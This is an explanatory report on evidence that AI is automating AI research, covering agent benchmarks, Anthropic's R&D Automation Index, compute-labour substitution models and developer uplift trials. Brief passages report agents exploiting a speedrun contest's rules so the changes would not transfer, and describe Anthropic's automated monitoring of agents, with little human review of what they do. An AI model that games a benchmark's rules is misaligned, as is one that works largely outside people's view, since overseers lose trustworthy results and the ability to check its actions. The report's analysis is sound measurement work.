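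The test estimates an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. To find the horizon, METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contestants said they had spent about 140 hours on six contributions that together saved 9.8 per cent of the training time. METR settled on roughly 16 hours for each 1 per cent, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

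METR then let agents spend up to $10,000 per run over five days, including the cost of chips for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but when METR timed their solutions again, the gains turned out to be noise. Four newer runs produced real gains, with expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the top of that range and cut training time by about 1.5 per cent, while GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1 per cent. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would have cut it by about 4 per cent.

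| | Anthropic's speed-up test | METR's NanoGPT test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | Plenty of room for improvement | Nearly two years of public optimisation |
| Best agent | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Result | About 52 times as fast | About 1.5 per cent less training time |
| Human comparison | 4 times as fast in 4–8 hours | 1 per cent for about 16 hours of work |

This is decent evidence that quantity can't always replace quality. The formula implies that enough spending on Opus 4.1 would match Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.1 made no progress within METR's budget. Even for the newer models, each doubling of spending added only about the same gain as the last.

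The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and judged about 70 per cent of the ideas good enough to merge, though these accounted for only 50 to 60 per cent of the time saved. He liked one from GPT-5.5, which had measured where each training step spent its time and then rewritten the code that loads data. He called most of the rest "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely permutations of a few settings. Some changes exploited the contest's rules, for instance by stopping training as soon as the model reached the target, and would not help train another model.

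The exact horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1 per cent improvement cost people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. METR may also have underestimated the agents. Its setup gave them continuous access to 32 chips, and experiments, many of them probably wasteful, made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. But cheaper experiments alone would probably not have raised the total improvement much. The starting code also included some improvements made by AI, which would have used up some of the easiest improvements.

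METR also tested agents working alone, while laboratories mostly use them with people. The technology news site The Decoder points out that the study left out several newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Given how much changed between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8, the horizons could already be out of date.

AI that is good at narrow optimisation can also produce a burst of progress that fades, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to it can never make the whole more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and least where it takes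 many, such as choosing the architecture of a large model. Some of the areas where checking is easy also have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

### Designing and analysing experiments

In April 2026, Anthropic published a test in which agents handled more of the research themselves, studying whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic measured progress as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute.

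The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, two people working 40 hours each would cost $12,000, plus the compute they used. So the agents weren't obviously cheaper, but they made over four times as much progress.

However, people had already done an important part of the work by choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules, so the agents could always check whether an idea had worked. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, which suggests some of what the agents found was specific to the test.

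### Deciding what to do next

Researchers use "taste" to mean judgement about which problems matter, which results to believe, and when to give up on an approach. This judgement separates good research from competent work. Anthropic says people still have better taste than AI, but it has also published one measurement that seems to show their advantage shrinking.

Anthropic collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. In each session, it found a point where the researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It then showed various Claude models only the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the human or the AI had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best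 model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

Anthropic chose these 129 moments because the human had done badly, so even an average suggestion had a good chance of winning. On a separate set of 127 moments when the human's next step was strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If every research decision resembled one of these two sets, people would have to go wrong in more than about two thirds of decisions for Mythos Preview to beat them on most.

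Cunningham and colleagues list the 64 per cent among the best evidence that progress could accelerate, but it doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than people. The increase from 51 per cent is more informative, since every model was tested on the same moments, but with 129 cases the margin of error on each figure is about 8 percentage points. All of these decisions were about the next step of a project that somebody had already chosen, and choosing a next step is easier than choosing a project.

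Other evidence on taste is mixed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated ideas were rated highly relative to human ones. They also cite a study by Trehan and Chopra that found weaknesses in both taste and execution.

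Anthropic answers sceptics by arguing that research taste may matter less than people think. Big ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If Claude does nearly all of that, each researcher can direct far more work even if Claude never develops good taste. This seems right, but a limited number of people would still have to choose among a growing number of options. Anthropic already has far more new ideas and initiatives than it can pursue.

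### How much of the work AI leads

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a figure meant to cover all its research and development. The R&D Automation Index rates tasks on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5:

| Level | Name | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
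| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person puts them together |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at level 5. A person therefore still supervises the work Claude "leads", and a task can count as led by Claude even if somebody spends hours checking it.

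The rise may overstate the underlying change. A task that moves from just below level 4 to just above it adds its full weight to the 26 per cent, even if the work has barely changed. If the tasks' true levels formed a bell curve that moved up without changing width, the published shares would fit an average rise of roughly one level, from about 2.8 to 3.7. That would be a large rise for six months, but it would not mean that AI's contribution had grown 26-fold.

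Anthropic had its own models make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. A model might rate the work of similar models too generously. The records could also bias the ratings, because agents leave a written trace of nearly everything they do, while people do some of their thinking in their heads or in conversation.

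In the same post, Anthropic said that its most-used internal platform for research and engineering had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analysed for that month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. People may approve the results, but they see very little of how the agents produce them.

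Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements that would make such figures easier to interpret. They want companies to track how much research AI has taken over by recording the number of researchers, how researchers spend their time, how compute is divided between uses, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. If AI really led a quarter of the work, researchers should be spending their time quite differently than before. They also propose controlled trials that compare people with AI, and records of how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and how often its errors escape review. No single measure would be enough. For instance, a rise in both high-stakes AI decisions and defects in AI-generated work would be more worrying than a rise in either alone.

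Anthropic has published some data on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research. In one week of July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and development, but about 12 per cent of the part that AI drove. AI therefore drove about twice as large a share of safety compute as of research and development compute overall. Compute is a rough guide, because some safety research needs a lot of human time and few chips.

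Most of this evidence comes from companies that choose what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called such releases patchy and the existing evidence not enough to measure or forecast automated research. Anthropic has since promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

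METR published an independent assessment of AI research at Anthropic on 5 November. According to Globaia's summary, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it worked. The assessment is a subjective estimate for one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

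## How AI labour combines with researchers and experiments

An input to research can grow very fast and still add little to total output. The simplest version of this is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who pointed out that extra processors can speed up only the parts of a program that can use them. If AI instantly did half the work of AI research, and nothing could substitute for the other half, research would go at most twice as fast. Instant coding could likewise only double the output of engineers who spend half their time on other work.

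If AI does a share α of the work, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α). Automating a quarter of the work raises output by at most a third, while automating 90 per cent can raise it tenfold. Most of the gain therefore comes when most of the work is already automated. Going from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the limit, as does automating the first half of the work.

### Why the ceiling may be higher

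Amdahl's law assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, but in real research one task can probably substitute for another to some extent. For example, if agents analyse every experiment more thoroughly, a laboratory learns more from each one and can choose its experiments less carefully. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If σ is zero, the ratio never changes and the scarcer input limits output. If σ is between 0 and 1, the inputs are complements, and adding more of one while the other stays fixed raises output only up to a limit. There is no such limit if σ is 1 or above.

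Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out the ceiling for a model in which AI can do some research tasks and only people can do the rest. With unlimited AI labour, research output relative to people working alone would be

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all (σ = 0), the speedup from automation follows Amdahl's law, so automating half the tasks can speed up research by at most a factor of 2. With σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, that ceiling rises to about 5.9.

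| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.1× | 5.4× |
| 50% | 2× | 4× | 5.9× | 59× |
| 90% | 10× | 100× | 370× | 760,000× |

Nobody has measured σ for research tasks, as Tadepalli acknowledges. He takes 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, which allows values from 0.17 to 0.83. Models like this draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces workers across whole economies, which may have little to do with AI research. The bottom right of the table also gives reason to doubt the formula, since it's hard to believe that automating 90 per cent of research could ever make it 760,000 times as productive.

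Even where the ceiling is high, a laboratory needs a lot of AI labour to get near it. With half the tasks automated and σ = 0.61, research output doubles when AI labour equals human labour, rises 4.3-fold when AI labour is ten times human labour, and rises 5.5-fold when it is a hundred times. The second tenfold increase therefore adds only about 27 per cent.

A laboratory can also have the opposite problem, with AI that can do most tasks but too few chips to run it on. Suppose AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, but the laboratory could only run as much AI labour as it had human labour. Output would only double, because people would still have to do some of the tasks that AI could do.

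In this model, an "automated" task is one that needs no people, so the model is difficult to apply to real laboratories. If the 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led in August had needed no people, the ceiling would have been 1.35 under Amdahl's law and about 2.2 at σ = 0.61. Supervision lowers those figures, but AI also speeds up work that people lead, which the model doesn't count as automated.

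### Weighting each input by what it costs

For modest changes, the growth-accounting rule from Cunningham and colleagues gives an estimate of the combined effect without requiring a value for σ. It weights each input's growth by its share of spending.

Take some invented numbers. Staff and experiment compute each triple in a year, while AI labour grows 20-fold, perhaps because eight times as much compute runs agents that each get 2.5 times as much done. If AI labour takes 5 per cent of spending, research effort grows by a factor of

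$$3^{0.95} \times 20^{0.05} \approx 3.3$$

If AI labour accounts for 25 per cent of spending, research effort grows 4.8-fold. If the share rises from 5 to 25 per cent during the year, the usual approach uses the average, 15 per cent, which gives about 4-fold growth.

No laboratory publishes this share, so outsiders have to guess it from other figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If experiments made up the other two thirds before agents arrived, agents would account for 5 per cent of the total, including their own cost, when spending on them reached about a sixth of researchers' salaries, and 25 per cent when it equalled those salaries.

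In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of inference a day at list prices, twice the cost of eight hours of work at METR's rate of $150 an hour. But OpenAI's researchers probably cost much more than $150 an hour, and its agents probably cost less than list price. Experiments have also become more expensive. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spend roughly $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, about triple its 2025 budget. So the agents' share could still be close to 5 per cent, or well above it.

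Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory publish its total research spending and an index of the prices it pays. Outsiders could then calculate how much its research effort had grown without learning how it splits spending between compute and staff. If spending tripled while prices fell by a fifth on average, research effort grew 3.75-fold. The laboratory would have to build the index itself, because compute prices fall quickly while wages don't, and no existing price index combines the two in the right proportions.

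The rule becomes less reliable when an input grows enormously. Spending shares show how much a little more of each input would help now, but that can change a lot by the time AI labour has grown 20-fold. If AI labour and the other inputs are complements, each further increase in AI labour helps less than the initial shares suggest.

### Agents and experiments compete for chips

AI labour and experiments both run on a laboratory's research chips, although the example above treats them as separate purchases. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, based on reported spending and guesses about the final training runs of individual models. For GPT-4.5, the largest of these models, it assumed that between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even the highest figure in each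 range gives a cost of only about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion total for research and development compute.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going public. Final training runs took 22.6 per cent of spending on research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, broadly defined to include generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released.

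These figures measure spending. Experiments may account for a smaller share of the actual computation, because they often leave chips idle while researchers fix failed jobs or wait between runs. Agents could reduce this idle time, for example by restarting failed runs at night, which would let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips.

Agents also use chips that could have run experiments. Suppose a laboratory triples its research compute in a year and raises the share that runs agents from 0.2 to 20 per cent, a hundredfold rise like the one OpenAI reported over six months. The compute running agents grows 300-fold, but the compute left for everything else grows only 2.4-fold instead of threefold. The growth-accounting rule has to include that loss as well as the gain. Using more agents also tends to increase the demand for experiments. In METR's NanoGPT test, for example, experiments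 accounted for most of the cost.

If a laboratory already divides its chips well, moving a few more of them to agents barely changes its research effort. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 per cent more experiment compute raises research effort by 0.45 per cent and 1 per cent more agent compute raises it by 0.05 per cent, with staff accounting for the rest. The best division is then 90 per cent of the chips for experiments and 10 per cent for agents. Raising the agents' share from 10 to 12 per cent gives the laboratory a fifth more agents, but research effort falls by about 0.1 per cent because the loss of experiments slightly outweighs the gain from extra agents.

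If each chip running agents did twice as much work, research effort would rise by about 3.5 per cent without the laboratory moving any chips. The best division of chips would stay at 90 to 10. If agents and the other inputs were strong complements, the agents' share might shrink, because the laboratory would need fewer chips to do the same routine work.

Agents that can do *new kinds* of work would justify a much larger share of compute. If 1 per cent more agent compute then raised research output by 0.15 per cent instead of 0.05 per cent, agents should get a quarter of the chips. In a well-run laboratory, a rising share therefore reflects better agents, and most of the extra research comes from that improvement rather than from the reallocation itself. OpenAI's hundredfold rise is probably better evidence of what its managers think agents can now do than of how much research has sped up.

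This changes if a laboratory has been slow to adopt agents. Suppose it gives them 1 per cent of its chips when 10 per cent would be best. Moving to 10 per cent raises research effort by about 7.5 per cent, and the first extra percentage point alone raises it by about 3 per cent. This gain comes from reallocating chips and doesn't require better agents, but the laboratory can only get it once.

Slow adoption also causes growth accounting to give agents too little weight. If compute is half of a laboratory's spending and agents use 1 per cent of that compute, their weight is 0.5 per cent when it should be 5 per cent. A laboratory can also give agents too much compute. In the same example, a 30 per cent share would leave research effort almost 6 per cent below its best level.

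### How laboratories have traded people for compute

The main attempt to measure how well labour and compute replace each other in AI research comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They looked at how four laboratories responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of compute, and a laboratory then uses 10 per cent more compute per employee, σ is 1. If it uses 20 per cent more, σ is about 2. If it changes nothing, σ is zero. They estimated

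$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. Each laboratory gets its own constant, so lasting differences between laboratories don't affect the result.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The tables contain 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year, though the date ranges listed give only 25. Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a company database. Wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job postings, visa records and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu based the price of compute on the rental price of the chips each laboratory was probably using.

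They had no figures for research compute over time, so they estimated it by dividing Epoch AI's estimates of each laboratory's training compute by three. They chose that ratio because The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024.

Their baseline model gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, the two replace each other easily, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could keep speeding up its research by adding AI labour.

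The second model is meant to account for experiments getting bigger as models do. Testing an idea for a frontier model may require an experiment close to the frontier in size, so progress depends on how many such experiments a laboratory can run. Whitfill and Wu define this number as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If experiments a thousandth of full size are good enough, the factor is 1,000. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that more labour adds nothing without more experiments.

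The two models lead to opposite conclusions from the same history. One uses the price of computation, which fell far relative to wages. Laboratories bought so much more computation that its share of their spending rose, as happens when one input can easily replace another. The other uses the cost of a frontier-sized experiment, which rose faster than wages because the AI models being built grew faster than computation got cheaper. Laboratories kept buying these experiments as they became more expensive, so they probably had no good replacement for them.

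Whitfill and Wu then tried several variations:

| Version | Baseline model | Frontier-experiment model |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may have begun to help | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only, where the wage data are best | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

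Whitfill and Wu describe the results as similar throughout, but the baseline estimate is less stable than that suggests. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the elasticity to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes. That estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so it can't rule out an elasticity of 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards, 1.49, is within one standard error of 1.

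The figures for research compute are the weakest part of the data. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute in 2024 as on final training runs, not a third as much. The Information's "training" category seems to include many experiments, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two. The constant in the equation would absorb this error if the ratio of research compute to final training compute stayed the same, but a changing ratio would bias the estimate. There is at least one sign that the ratio does change. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, although OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

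This problem is worse for the frontier-experiment model. Dividing training compute by three in every year means the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu concede in a footnote that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Once they control for training compute, research compute no longer varies, so the result depends entirely on how headcount moved with wages and prices.

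The same flaw weakens an argument against the baseline. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the elasticity, yet the elasticity changes completely. But their figures for research compute are their figures for training compute divided by three, so the elasticity would probably have changed whichever model was right.

The second result is also hard to reconcile with how laboratories behave. If the number of frontier experiments had stayed constant and extra labour was useless without more of them, the new staff at laboratories that doubled or tripled in size each year would have added nothing. Either the number of useful experiments grew, perhaps because researchers learned to extrapolate from smaller ones, or the extra staff helped in other ways.

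Other weaknesses affect both models. The headcounts include people who do no research. Wages, staff and compute all rose over the same few years, which makes their effects hard to separate. The data also provide no evidence about AI labour, since Whitfill and Wu assume that people did all the work. The study shows how to estimate the elasticity, but its two estimates leave the value very uncertain.

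### Whether better researchers need fewer experiments

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute is less of a bottleneck than economists' estimates from other industries suggest. One widely cited estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Applied to AI research, with compute fixed and labour and compute initially equally important, this value would cap software progress at about six times its current pace, even with unlimited superhuman researchers. Forethought finds any cap below ten times implausible.

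Researchers need compute only to run experiments, and good researchers can get by with less of it. They can choose experiments that are more likely to be informative, stop unpromising ones early, and test ideas on smaller models. They can also reduce the compute each experiment needs by improving algorithms. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level.

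One objection is that reducing the compute needed for experiments on older models doesn't help much if researchers need to test ideas near the frontier. As algorithms improve, a laboratory also trains more capable models, so its largest training runs still take as much compute as before, and it can run no more frontier-sized experiments than before. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the number of frontier-sized experiments the world could run has fallen. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did.

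That is a good argument against treating frontier experiments as irreplaceable, but it doesn't show that labour replaced them. Total experiment compute was also growing quickly, and researchers may have needed more medium-sized experiments. The argument also leaves open what would happen if a laboratory's compute stopped growing while AI labour kept increasing.

The evidence on small experiments is less encouraging. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the algorithmic improvements that add most to capability at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli uses, accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and found that nearly all of it came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the model. Changes that helped equally at every size improved efficiency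 only about 2.6-fold.

A laboratory that tested these ideas only on very small models would have undervalued the best ones. It might still have spotted them by testing each idea at several small sizes and checking whether the benefit grew with size. Good researchers already do this, and better AI might learn more from the same tests, but nobody knows how far they can extrapolate before they need a large run.

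Forethought's stronger argument is that estimates from manufacturing, which compare factories with more or fewer workers per machine, don't show what would happen if the workers became much more intelligent. It cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that AI researchers don't think compute is the only thing limiting progress.

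Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which would cap the pace of progress at 32 times the current pace or higher. It thinks the exact value matters little early in an acceleration, which seems to understate its importance a bit. With compute fixed, a thousandfold increase in research labour would speed up progress about 10-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and about 32-fold at an elasticity of 1. That threefold difference matters a lot for whether several years of progress could happen in one.

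### What a randomised trial could measure

Past spending can't settle this, because laboratories chose their own mix of people and compute for reasons outsiders can't see. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a laboratory instead give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare how much progress they make. Whitfill and Wu also plan to run randomised trials. The drawback is that a laboratory would have to give some teams fewer people or chips than it thinks they need.

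Cunningham and colleagues suggest making such a trial cheaper by using AI labour instead of human labour. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but managers make similar guesses whenever they set a budget.

The trouble with doubling is that it reveals very little about the elasticity, even if everyone's answers are accurate. Suppose labour and compute are equally important at the start and compute stays fixed:

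| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 2× the labour | Output with 100× the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 1.36× | 2.7× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 10× |
| 2.58 | 1.47× | 35× |

No trial of research teams could reliably distinguish 1.36 from 1.47, because luck affects research by far more than that difference. With a hundred times the labour, the differences would be easy to detect. A laboratory could not hire a hundred times as many people for an experiment, but it could give some teams a hundred times as many agents as others. AI labour would therefore make the trial more informative as well as cheaper.

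The results would then apply to the agents the laboratory has now. If a hundred times as many agents achieved only 2.7 times as much, the cause could be a shortage of experiments or copies of one model producing the same ideas. To tell these apart, the trial would also have to vary experiment compute. If tripling that compute helped teams with many agents much more than teams with few, a shortage of experiments was probably the cause.

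The length of the trial would matter too. Economists usually find higher elasticities over longer periods, because people need time to reorganise their work around an input that has become plentiful. A team that suddenly had a hundred times as many agents would probably waste most of them at first, so a trial of only a few weeks could make experiments look harder to replace than they are.

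## How much AI raises the output of the people who use it

Several researchers have compared how individuals work with and without AI, in trials smaller than the one Cunningham and colleagues propose. Others have surveyed people who use AI or counted what they produce. The results range from a 19 per cent slowdown to a fourfold gain, partly because AI has improved and partly because the studies measure different things.

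### Four meanings of uplift

AI can reduce the time a task takes, increase the number of things a person produces, increase the value of that person's work, or speed up the research that work is part of. People call all four effects "uplift", but their sizes can differ a lot, even for one person on one day.

In a note on measuring productivity, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review and merge. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five, so the engineer finishes four documents and 0.8 of a pull request. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour but doesn't help with documents. With the same split, the engineer now finishes four documents and four pull requests.

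METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. The same day then gives four different figures:

| What is compared | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests finished | 4 ÷ 0.8 | 5× |
| Time to do the new day's work without and with AI | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 3× |
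| Value of the day's work | 4 ÷ 1.79 | 2.24× |
| Time to do the old day's work without and with AI | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.67× |

The engineer can truthfully claim to do today's work three times as fast as without AI. But when each pull request took five hours, nobody would have written four in a day, so the claim assumes a workload that nobody would have taken on without AI. The documents still take as long as they did before.

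Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, show that the last three figures always come in this order under certain conditions. If a task of type *j* takes time $t_j$ and the person does $x_j$ of them, with 0 for before AI and 1 for after, then

$$\frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j} \;\le\; \text{uplift in value} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

The left side measures time saved on the old mix of tasks, and the right side measures time saved on the new mix. The proof assumes that doubling every output doubles the total value and that people divide their time in the most valuable way. If people misjudge how much AI helps them, the order can change.

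The gap between time saved and value gained is largest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. One of the two economists began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once it could produce a working app in one attempt. Each app would have taken him months by hand, so the time saved looks very large. But he had built almost none before, which suggests they were never worth much to him. For tasks like these, the time saved can exceed the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor.

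### METR's trials

METR ran its first trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

The slowdown result is out of date, because those tools were much weaker than today's agents. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant, because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had compared people's estimates with the results of a field experiment on the same people, using the same measure.

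In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which had begun in August 2025 and included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, which makes them about 1.22 times as fast, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more. New recruits took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

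METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can change its result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 65 hours without AI and 47 with it, a saving of 28 per cent. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will show no saving.

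METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Some participants didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Participants who ran several agents at once found it hard to record how long a task took, because they worked on something else while waiting for the agents.

METR believes selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. But the missing developers are likely to be the heaviest users of AI, and so the most similar to researchers at AI companies. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much faster.

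METR therefore began to change the design. One option is a shorter, more intensive trial with higher pay, so that people are willing to follow the rules. Another is to assign everyone the same tasks, which stops people from holding any back but is less like their normal work. METR could also randomise people instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would make it even harder to recruit people who depend on AI, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

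*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses comparing people who use one model with people who use its successor, so that nobody would have to give up AI. If three successive models each made people 1.3 times as fast as the previous model did, the three together would make them 2.2 times as fast. But errors in the comparisons would multiply too, and researchers would still have to measure the gain from the first model.

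### What people report

Surveys avoid the need to find people who will work without AI, but respondents have to imagine what they would have done without it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students.

Three of the questions were about value: how many months people would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI; how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them; and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median answers corresponded to 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI as without it.

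The median answer to a separate question about speed was a speedup of 3 times. METR expected higher answers to this question because people do some tasks only when AI makes them quick. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't help with the rest. The week's tasks would have taken 3.9 times as long without AI, even if the website hardly matters to the academic's research.

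METR also asked one of the value questions about other dates. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and people expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

The exact figures are open to doubt. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and many of the other respondents came from its staff's professional networks. Answers to the questions about months and fractions should have roughly agreed but didn't. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people claimed gains of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

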